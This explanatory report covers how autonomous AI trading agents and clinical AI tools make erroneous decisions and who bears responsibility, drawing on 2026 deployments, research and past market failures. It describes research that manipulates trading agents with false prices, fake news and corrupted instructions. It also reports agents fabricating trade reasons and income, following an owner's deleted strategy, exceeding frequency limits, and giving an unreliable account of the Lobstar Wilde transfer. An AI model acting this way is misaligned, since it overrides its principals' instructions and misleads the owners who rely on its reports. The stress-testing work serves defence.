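# Autonomous AI Decisions in Finance and Clinical Triage: How Erroneous Trades and Misdiagnoses Arise and Who Bears Responsibility

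## What these systems decide, and what it means to act without sign-off

An autonomous AI decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out without a person first approving the individual case. In finance, the decision is usually whether to buy or sell a security, and how much of it. In medicine, it may be how urgently a patient needs care, what condition the patient has, or whether a prescription should continue. Trading firms have run automatic strategies for decades, and hospitals have long used software to score patients' risk. But in 2026, ordinary brokerage customers became able to hand an account to a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the American state of Utah let software take part in prescribing medicines.

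A *sign-off* is a person's approval of a particular decision before it takes effect. *Human review* is broader and covers any check by a person, before or after the action. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or accounts, as well as producing text. Regulators define agents differently. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, uses the term for any service that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, whether or not it contains a language model.

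### Three ways to automate a trade

A fixed-rule algorithm follows conditions that a person wrote beforehand. One example is Composer, a product of the financial company SoFi. Customers set the rules and can test them on past prices before switching them on, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* Such a program places the same orders every time it receives the same prices. If it makes a bad trade, somebody can usually read the rules and find out why.

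Engineers build a predictive model by fitting it to years of market data rather than writing its central rule themselves. The model returns a number, such as a forecast that a share will rise 0.3% in the next ten minutes. A short fixed rule then places a buy order if the expected rise exceeds the cost of trading. The order is easy to explain, but the forecast is much harder to explain because it depends on a pattern encoded in thousands or millions of fitted values.

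A language-model agent starts from an instruction in ordinary English. At Robinhood, an American retail broker, the customer's chatbot connects to the account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use external services. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent can fetch a price, check whether a share can be traded, simulate an order to see any warnings, place an order, or cancel an open one. The language model chooses which operations to use, in what sequence, and with what quantities.

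Some instructions leave more for the model to decide than others. In one example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% or more in a day. That is nearly a fixed rule, though the model still has to decide whether to measure the fall from the previous day's close or the current day's high. In another example, the customer asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers" from the AI supply chain, chosen from news and industry reports. The customer has not defined "little-known", so the model has to, and its definition may change from one day to the next.

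### Scores, diagnoses and advice

The risk score inside a hospital's electronic records is the oldest of the clinical systems. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results as staff enter them, recalculates the chance that a patient is deteriorating, and alerts a nurse or doctor when that number crosses a threshold. It directs staff attention but does not treat patients, and a patient whose score stays low may get less attention.

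Other devices make a diagnosis on their own. The standard example is software for diabetic eye disease. A staff member photographs the retina, the program reports whether it has found disease, and no eye specialist reads the image before the patient hears the result. The task is narrow, and the program has only a few possible answers.

Chatbots that advise patients directly have no such list. A person describes a symptom in their own words to a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, and the reply may name possible causes, suggest a treatment, or tell the person to go to hospital now. There may be no clinician involved. The chatbot cannot examine the patient, so its reply depends on what the person thought to mention.

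Some newer products combine several of these steps. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app sold by Nolla Health, a New York company, that scores acne from a face scan, weighs the score against the patient's medical history, picks a treatment and sends a prescription to a pharmacy.

### What counts as an error

An *erroneous trade* is one that the account holder or firm did not intend or authorise, whereas a *losing trade* is one they intended but that lost money. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock. If the agent does so and the price falls, the customer has made a losing trade. If the agent buys $2,000 of Ford instead, the trade is erroneous, even if the price rises and the customer profits.

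The distinction works well for narrow instructions but poorly for broad ones. A customer who asks an agent to look for opportunities overnight has no particular trade in mind. If the agent buys an obscure mining share at 3 a.m., the purchase falls within the search the customer authorised, and within the spending limit if there was one. Many disputes about agent trading are likely to be of this kind, where the customer says "I never wanted that" and the broker can point to an instruction that permits it.

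*Triage* means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. *Under-triage* assigns too low a level of urgency, and *over-triage* assigns too high a level. A triage error can occur without a wrong diagnosis, and vice versa. A chatbot may correctly recognise an asthma attack but endanger the patient by advising an appointment later in the week. Or it may mistake a leaking aorta for a kidney stone but still send the patient at once to an emergency department, where staff can find the real cause. When a system advises people at home, the urgency level it assigns often matters more than the diagnosis.

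### Four arrangements of human involvement

At one end, the AI advises and a person acts. When Robinhood opened its accounts to agents in May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had recently gained features for analysing a user's finances but could not yet trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The user had to place any order it suggested.

A person may instead approve each action. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a ChatGPT plugin in November 2026 that prepares orders inside the conversation. The plugin shows a confirmation card for each order and executes it only after the user accepts, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT*.

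Under supervision, the system acts first while a person watches and can interrupt it. Robinhood's May launch allowed this. The Decoder reported that customers received a notification of every trade and could disconnect the agent at any time.

Finally, some systems act without anyone reviewing each decision. Nolla is due to reach this point in Utah after its first 500 patients. From then on, HealthDay reports, a physician will spot-check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, which could leave up to 90% unread by any clinician.

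Supervision can lapse more easily than the definitions suggest. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a planned use in which an agent runs a strategy overnight while the customer sleeps. Notifications still arrive, but the customer isn't awake to see them. Robinhood itself warns in *Put institutional power to work* that agents may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

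The word "autonomous" therefore describes the arrangement at least as much as the software. Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, already let clients connect ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots to draft orders for approval. In October 2026 it added an option for eligible clients to let the connected AI submit orders without the client approving each one. A client could switch between the two arrangements and keep the same model. Coinbase moved in the opposite direction. According to The Paypers, its new plugin requires approval of each trade, which its earlier custom connection to ChatGPT did not.

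A system promoted as autonomous may still need human approval. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), a January press release from the Utah Department of Commerce, called Doctronic's software "autonomous". In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Those renewals were not autonomous decisions in any useful sense, even if the software could have made them alone.

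Software still limits which arrangement is sensible, and the DRCF's scale is meant to capture both in five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An operator handles a bounded task from start to finish once a person authorises it, as when a client tells an agent to trim any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8%. A collaborator starts work on its own initiative but still needs human approval for high-impact decisions. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most deployments at the lower to middle levels and considered the top two mostly theoretical. An overnight trading agent with approvals switched off is hard to place on this scale because it has something of the collaborator's initiative without the required human approval.

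### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Retail brokers moved quickly. According to Finder, the investing platform Public launched first, on March 31, followed by Robinhood on May 27, Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi's Composer in late June. These early products mostly suited people willing to connect their own chatbot. At the end of September, Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers agents inside its app, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

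The availability of agents doesn't show how much customers use them. Robinhood told Roberts that customers had opened over 150,000 agent accounts through the earlier, more technical route, or about one for every 190 customers. It also said that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That figure is probably not a count of completed trades, since it would mean some 200 a day for each account. It is also almost three times the average at Charles Schwab, a far larger broker, which handled 10.7 million trades a day in the third quarter, according to *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms*. Counting price checks and other requests for data would explain the gap.

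Not all of these accounts trade unsupervised. Roberts describes Robinhood's confirmation step as opt-in, but Robinhood says approvals are on by default for its in-app agents. The company is the better source on its own settings, and by its description a customer has to choose to give up sign-off. Charles Schwab was more cautious. In November it was piloting a connection to Claude for a select group, with the client "in-the-loop" on trades. In Britain, research for *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), commissioned by the FCA, the country's financial regulator, found that one adult in five was open to AI making decisions for them.

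In health care, AI faces much stricter rules when it acts than when it advises. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about a symptom without state approval. State and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's prescription renewals came first, in January. After the state's medical licensing board objected, Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it.

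In October the state went further, and Nolla began writing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, with a physician checking each early prescription before release. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots: August AI, for refills of existing medicines, and Expect Fitness, whose software assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans. In both, a licensed professional reviews the output at first. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test further tools.

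### Speed, reversal and who notices

An order that reaches an exchange can execute in milliseconds, long before anyone reads a notification. The agent can also trade repeatedly. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release version, allows scheduled tasks to run as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. A chatbot answers a patient just as fast, but the harm develops more slowly, as the illness progresses. Someone with chest pain who reads that it can wait until next week stays at home, and the damage builds over hours or days.

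A trade is hard to undo from the moment it executes. Under the same employee agreement, switching the agent off stops new instructions but does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. The customer can usually sell what the agent wrongly bought at the current market price, and money can in principle make up the difference. A wrong urgency level, by contrast, is almost effortless to correct in the first hour, when a phone call may be enough. Once heart muscle has died, neither correcting the urgency level nor paying compensation can restore it.

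Trades also leave better records. Robinhood (2026) says its support staff can look up what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. But the record only establishes that a trade happened, and the customer has to look at the account to judge whether they wanted it. Brokers and market regulators can compare orders across many accounts and may notice a pattern that no single customer could see.

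Ordinarily, nobody sees both the medical advice a chatbot gives and what happens to the patient. The chatbot company has a record of the conversation, but the outcome is recorded at a hospital, which often doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. A patient who was told to wait and recovered by luck may never learn that the advice was bad. Over-triage is even harder to spot in individual cases, because a needless trip to an emergency department looks prudent.

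A human check therefore helps only if it comes in time to limit the harm. In Nolla's second stage, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. That is defensible for acne creams whose most likely side effects, according to the company's chief executive, are redness, dryness and peeling, because a doctor who finds a bad prescription on Friday can still stop the treatment. A Friday review would come too late for a trading order that executed on Monday, or for a stroke patient whom a chatbot had told to sleep off the symptoms.

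## How a trading agent comes to place an order nobody wanted

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy $400 of a share whenever its price falls 2% in a day, and the share trades at about $20. The agent's software fetches the latest price and perhaps some news. It puts these into a prompt with the customer's instruction and a record of what the account holds, and the language model returns a decision. The software turns the decision into an order call, a short structured message with the share's ticker, the side (buy or sell) and the quantity. The broker executes the order and returns a confirmation, which the agent should add to its record. If everything works, the customer ends up with 20 shares.

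Any of these steps can fail while the rest work, and the broker will still receive a valid order from an authorised account. The order does not show whether the agent relied on an out-of-date price or had already bought the same shares that morning.

### Prices and news

Information can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, because a language model takes a while to answer. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, which splits the work among several language-model roles. Even in its fastest configuration, the median decision took more than four minutes. By then the $20 share may have recovered, so the agent would be buying after the dip has ended.

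Information can also be false. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, replayed one month of American share prices to agents that each started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large stocks. The agents were either "adaptive", choosing their own tools and steps as they went, or "procedural", always moving from analysis to decision to order. The researchers interfered with one component at a time.

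In one run, the adaptive agent was fed false prices. On October 22 they showed Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the false prices showed both rebounding sharply, and the agent sold everything. Each decision made sense given the prices, but a person who saw Microsoft lose 61% in a day would probably have checked another source before buying.

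Fake news did less damage. The adaptive agent returned 11.6% over the month with genuine news and 5.3% with fabricated news. That gap is only suggestive, because Yan and colleagues report one return per condition, with no range, and the same agent made 7.8% with no news.

Wang and Saxena gave three current models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) one position to manage. All three sold the whole position after a single fake headline. They also sold in response to the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The result shows that newer models can still be fooled by fake news, but not that agents are more gullible than people, since human traders fell for the Emulex release too.

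Accurate data can also mislead an agent if the software shows only part of it. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their company, DX Research Group, ran on cryptocurrency markets. The first had 3,505 agents, which traded their owners' real money in 12 memecoins (tokens with little use beyond speculation) for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second ran from June to August, with roughly 100 agents active at a time, mostly in practice accounts that used live prices. Although the company is reporting on its own product, most of what it reports is unflattering, which lessens the usual reason for suspicion.

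Agents in the second fleet saw a leaderboard that included the three biggest gainers. They bought the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although market conditions were much the same for both. An owner who asked for the best opportunity in the market was likely to get one of the nine that the software displayed.

### The instruction and the strategy

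An agent often works from several instructions at once. Owners in both DX fleets set five sliders, including risk and trading frequency, and could also write a strategy in plain English. When the two conflicted, agents in the first fleet followed the sliders. Agents in the second often followed the text, and traded far more often than the frequency slider allowed. An owner who chose the lowest frequency but wrote an urgent strategy would have had a fairly quiet agent in the first fleet and a very active one in the second.

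An agent can also keep following instructions that its owner has deleted. Barton and colleagues found one agent that ran 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing the text three weeks later. Positions it opened after the deletion were clearly erroneous trades, because the owner had withdrawn the instruction behind them.

A corrupted instruction can change how often an agent trades as well as what it buys. When Yan and colleagues reversed the directional cues in the adaptive agent's instructions, its trades for the month rose from 47 to 391, and at one point it had almost all its money in a single stock. The procedural agent followed a fixed sequence, which left less room for the error to grow, so it chose worse trades but made about as many as before.

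An agent's written reasoning may not be a reliable check on whether it has understood a risk. Agents in the second DX fleet used leverage, so their positions were larger than the money behind them. The exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, such a position when losses have used up most of that money. In 45% of entries, the agent worked out how far the price could move before liquidation, then took a position of the same size anyway. Of the positions with this calculation, 5.8% ended in liquidation, against 1.2% of those without. Barton and colleagues think agents did the calculation mostly when they were already trading aggressively. Whether or not they are right, the calculation didn't restrain the agents. Median leverage was five times in both the calmest and the wildest markets, and the owner's risk slider was the best predictor of leverage.

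### The record of holdings

Suppose the agent following the $400 instruction buys 20 shares at 10:00, but the purchase never reaches its record. At 10:01 the share is still down 2% and the record still shows no holding, so the agent buys again. If it checks every minute, which Robinhood's test with its own employees allowed, and keeps buying, it would spend $24,000 in an hour.

Yan and colleagues created this fault deliberately by changing the holdings that the agent saw while leaving the real account untouched. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more. Every repeat purchase was an erroneous trade by the definition in the previous section. But the agent's return for the month rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because the stock's price went up, so a customer who looked only at the balance would not have noticed the errors.

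The procedural agent saw the opposite error, a holding that never went away however often it sold, so it kept selling. Once it had sold everything it owned, it was short selling, which means selling borrowed shares that it would have to buy back later. Its average exposure grew to almost 6.5 times its capital. The sales brought in cash, so the cash balance rose even as the account's total value fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82 by the end of the month.

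An agent can be wrong about its own account even when nobody has tampered with the account's records. In the false-price run, the researchers falsified the prices and news but not the holdings. The adaptive agent sold its nine Apple shares on October 23, then decided to do nothing on October 24 on the grounds that it still held them. Agents in the second DX fleet also invented income from funding payments, which their practice accounts never paid.

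Yan and colleagues forced the fault at every step, so their experiments provide little evidence of how often such faults occur. They also left out fees and let the procedural agent sell short on a scale that a broker's margin rules would probably have stopped. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details, because an agent that corrects its position by comparing a target with a record will repeat the same correction for as long as the record is wrong.

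### The order call

Some brokers' systems accept orders in dollars, some in shares, and some in either, depending on which field the software fills in. To buy $400 of a $20 share, an agent should enter 400 as the dollar amount or 20 as the number of shares. If it enters 400 as the number of shares, it spends $8,000.

This error multiplies the intended order by the share price in dollars. At $1 a share, the two readings give the same order, so a developer who tests the agent on cheap shares may never notice the fault. At $500 a share, the mistaken order comes to $200,000, and the broker will reject it unless the customer has that much. The costly errors occur at prices in between, where the order is far too large but the account can still pay for it.

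An agent may also misjudge whether its order went through. In one of their trials, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of calls to outside tools failed even though the connection had reported success, with the error message inside an apparently normal reply. An agent that misses such an error records a purchase that never happened. It can be worse when an order succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, because an agent that tries again buys twice.

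A platform can also carry out only part of an instruction, opening a position without the loss limit its owner wanted. Over one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions in the second fleet lacked the protective order that should have closed them at a set loss. The platform had hit a quota on such orders and did not retry.

### Why a small error rate isn't small

If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each decision right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 decisions in a row right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. It therefore has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one error. In general, if an agent makes *n* decisions and each has probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

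The 3,505 agents in the first DX fleet made 7.5 million decisions in 21 days, or about 100 a day each. If each decision were 99.9% reliable, a given agent would have about an 88% chance of making at least one error over the three weeks. Most of the decisions were to do nothing, however, and an error there would at most miss an opportunity. Only about 300,000 decisions, or 86 per agent, led to an action on the blockchain. Counting only those, the chance of at least one error falls to about 8%, so nearly 300 agents would still be expected to make one.

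The 99.9% is an assumption and may be too high. Barton and colleagues report that 13.3% of the first fleet's trades involved material the agent had made up at the start, and 6.1% did three weeks later. Both figures are well above one in a thousand, but they aren't error rates for orders, because an owner might still accept a trade that had an invented reason.

The calculation's weaker assumption is that errors are independent. Errors tend to repeat, since an agent that confuses dollars with shares on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. This repetition makes a given customer more likely to see no error at all, but it makes the outcome much worse for customers who do see one. For the same reason, a clean record over a few hundred trades in one type of share is weak evidence that the agent will handle the next type correctly.

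### Execution without brakes

Orders execute so fast that any automatic check has to come between the model's decision and the exchange. Wang and Saxena looked for such checks in 15 academic trading systems selected from 127 candidate papers. They rated each design on nine measures, four for how well it handles a market shock and five for how well it resists manipulation, and then examined the seven systems whose code was public.

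None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model to answer. With TradingAgents, that could take four minutes while prices fall. None describes both tracing a news item to its source and confirming it elsewhere before trading on it. None of the seven code releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once a loss reaches a set size) outside the model. Some designs have the model monitor its risk, but then the check can fail along with the decision. Four of the releases lacked a component described in the paper or documentation, and QuantAgent's lacked its risk-monitoring agent.

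These are research prototypes, and none of the seven releases contains the code that would send an order to a broker. Anyone who trades with one must write that code and could add limits there. Retail brokers can also impose their own limits, such as spending caps and separate accounts. A poor rating for the other eight systems means only that the paper doesn't mention a control. The code audit also relied heavily on a language model, although separate pattern searches covered the most important parts, such as order submission and risk limits. The findings matter most for the many people who copy these designs. One design, TradingAgents, has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

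### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away a large holding of cryptocurrency in what it described as an attempt to make a small gift. This was a transfer rather than a trade, but it passed through the same steps. Минфин's *Торговый ИИ-бот случайно перевел пользователю токены на $250 000* (2026) reports that the agent's creator, OpenAI developer Nik Pash, said he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and an X account for posting about its trades. Its task was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, according to 24.KG's *Пользователь соцсетей попросил деньги у нейросети и получил $250 тысяч*. Users then launched a memecoin named after the agent and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet.

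An X user replied to one of the agent's posts and asked for 4 SOL, then worth $320 to $350, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its Lobstar tokens, more than 50 million.

Reports of the tokens' value differ mainly because they use prices from different moments. The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the time of the transfer, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The price then rose as the story spread, and they were briefly worth $442,000, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes, but there were few buyers and the price fell as he sold, so he made only about $40,000.

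The usual explanation, suggested by another X user, is that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a reply from an outside service and sent 52.439 million, which would be a units error by a factor of 1,000 in the order call. This is plausible but fits the numbers only loosely, since 52,439 tokens were worth about $250 at the time, rather less than 4 SOL. The intended gift times 1,000 would also have to match the wallet's entire balance by coincidence. An agent that had lost track of its holdings and mistook its whole balance for a small one could have made the same transfer.

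The agent posted that it had been trying to send four dollars, which is neither 4 SOL nor the value of 52,439 tokens. This explanation doesn't settle what went wrong, because a language model generates an account of its own mistake the same way it generates any other text. A log of the tool calls would be far better evidence.

None of these reports offers evidence that somebody staged the episode, though it is reasonable to wonder, because the publicity raised the token's price and the agent joked that this was its best advertising campaign so far. Pash's comments afterwards make an accident plausible. ITC.ua quotes him advising other builders not to give their agents guardrails or tell them what they must not do.

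### Poor judgement, faithfully executed

An agent can get every one of these steps right and still buy bad investments. Its trades are then losing rather than erroneous, and it may lack skill at choosing investments. Its profits don't show whether it has that skill, because most of a portfolio's return comes from the market as a whole.

*Market exposure*, often called beta, measures how strongly an account moves with the market. An account with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise or fall half as much. *Alpha* is the part of the return that remains after subtracting what the exposure alone would have earned. In its simplest form:

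account return − cash return = alpha + beta × (market return − cash return) + noise

Suppose the market returns 12% in a year and cash pays 4%. An account with a beta of 0.5 should return 4% plus half of the 8% difference, or 8%. If an agent makes exactly 8%, its alpha is zero, and its owner could have had the same result by putting half the money in an index fund and keeping the rest in cash. In a bad year, the same account would look skillfully managed because it would lose only about half as much as the market.

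*Look-ahead bias* can also make an agent look more profitable in testing than it would be in live trading. It occurs when a test on historical prices lets the agent use information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. If a database files news only by date, the simulated agent can buy at that day's 16:00 price, which traders set before they knew the results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad. With the headlines filed by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its minute of publication and filled the order at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

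A language model's training data may also include text about the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation.

Wang's benchmark is designed to control for all of this. Six models traded shares in 56 large American companies over three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rise of 2026 up to November. They made trading decisions once every five trading days. Each period included some runs with real company names and some with the names and dates disguised. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' picks did no better than random shares from the same sector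 on the same day. The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly, with 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at the bottom.

With about a year of daily returns, an agent in a single run would need an alpha of around 14% a year to stand out from noise, so the average over all the runs is stronger evidence. The models were small to mid-sized, and each made its decision in one reply, without tools or a long memory. A better-equipped agent might do better, though these results give no evidence that it would.

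The agents were good at obeying rules, and an agent like this will carry out a bad plan as reliably as a good one. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna, Wang added one line to the prompt, asking the agent to hold at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. The share of money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. The rule changed how much the agent invested but did not improve its choice of stocks.

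Larger models haven't clearly done better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related task. Each model wrote a program to pick Chinese shares, using data from 2022 and 2023 and at most five trial runs, and the program then traded unchanged through 2024. Testing the models at different levels of reasoning effort produced 38 programs. The market rose 17.1%. Thirteen programs made money, but only one beat the market, a GPT-6 Sol program at medium effort that made 18.4%. Qian and colleagues overlook this exception when they write in their abstract that no model beat the market, but it deserves little weight. The same model made 1.4% at low effort and lost 2.5% at high effort, which looks more like luck than skill.

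GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the nine models. It made 10.7%, mainly by holding cash on three days out of four, which let it avoid a sharp fall early in the year. Its program had no prior access to the 2024 data, but the model's training data probably included information about 2024, so some of that caution could come from memory. The top entry on the public leaderboard is Kepler-1, which nearly doubled its money. It is a proprietary strategy from Einsia AI, which also runs the benchmark, so outsiders would need to test it before giving the result much weight.

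Live arenas avoid look-ahead bias because models trade before the outcomes are known. LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader send models prices and news as they appear, and Alpha Arena gave six models $10,000 each in real money. But Wang points out that each trading day happens only once, so nobody can rerun LiveTradeBench's 50 days to see whether the winner would win again, or test a newer model on the same days. A rerun might well give a different result. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points.

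The DX fleets are the closest thing to a large live test, and neither showed an edge. In the first, 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit. In the second, agents closed 41% of their trades at a gain over four days in August, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Small chance differences in timing could determine which agents appeared successful. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21.

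So a customer whose agent has been profitable for a few months has learned very little about its skill. If every agent in Robinhood's 150,000 or so agent accounts had no skill and an even chance of beating the market in any given month, independently of the others, about 37 would still beat it 12 months in a row, and their owners would understandably mistake that luck for skill.

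## How one firm's faulty orders become a market event

An agent's faulty order usually hurts only the account the agent trades for, but it affects other traders when it moves the price at which they trade.

Suppose buyers have standing orders for 1,000 shares at $20.00, another 1,000 at $19.95, and so on down in steps of five cents. A program that sells 10,000 shares at once sells at ten of these prices, the last being $19.55. If buyers had wanted only 100 shares at each price, the same sale would have gone through 100 prices and ended at $15.05. A market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price is called *liquidity*. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the small gap between the two prices.

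Market makers can withdraw their offers instantly, and they are most likely to do so when prices suddenly fall. The next seller then gets a worse price. The fall also triggers investors' stop-loss orders, and brokers sell the holdings of customers who have lost too much on borrowed money. Each sale pushes the price lower and can set off more sales. Either a faulty order or a genuine one can start this sequence.

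### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On one morning in 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in conventional software. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

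Knight sent orders to exchanges through a router called SMARS, which took in a "parent" order and sent out smaller "child" orders until the parent was complete. In July 2012, Knight was updating SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, the yes-or-no setting that had switched Power Peg on.

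Power Peg once counted the shares already traded so that it could stop when a parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the old function would keep sending orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same flag would now start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

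At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. An agent that keeps buying because its record never shows a holding has much the same fault, but Knight's system traded faster, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second.

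Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began sending faulty orders too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

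Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they entered the router, and none compared the orders going in with those coming out. The account that collected the unexplained positions had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also capped the prices of some orders, but the cap didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

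Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. But the SEC describes no wider crash, perhaps because Knight was buying about as much as it was selling.

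### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The flash crash two years earlier involved an order that the customer intended. A mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a falling market. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a joint report by the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

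The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund had earlier made a sale using manual trading and algorithms that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts, and they soon began selling them. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no buyer who intends to hold the contracts has appeared.

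In a simplified version of this loop, each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, which adds 0.09 × *m* contracts to the algorithm's sales in the next minute. If *m* is above about 11, sales grow each minute. At the worst moment, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

By then, standing orders to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

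The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so more than half of the sale took place while prices were recovering. The selling alone therefore can't explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much.

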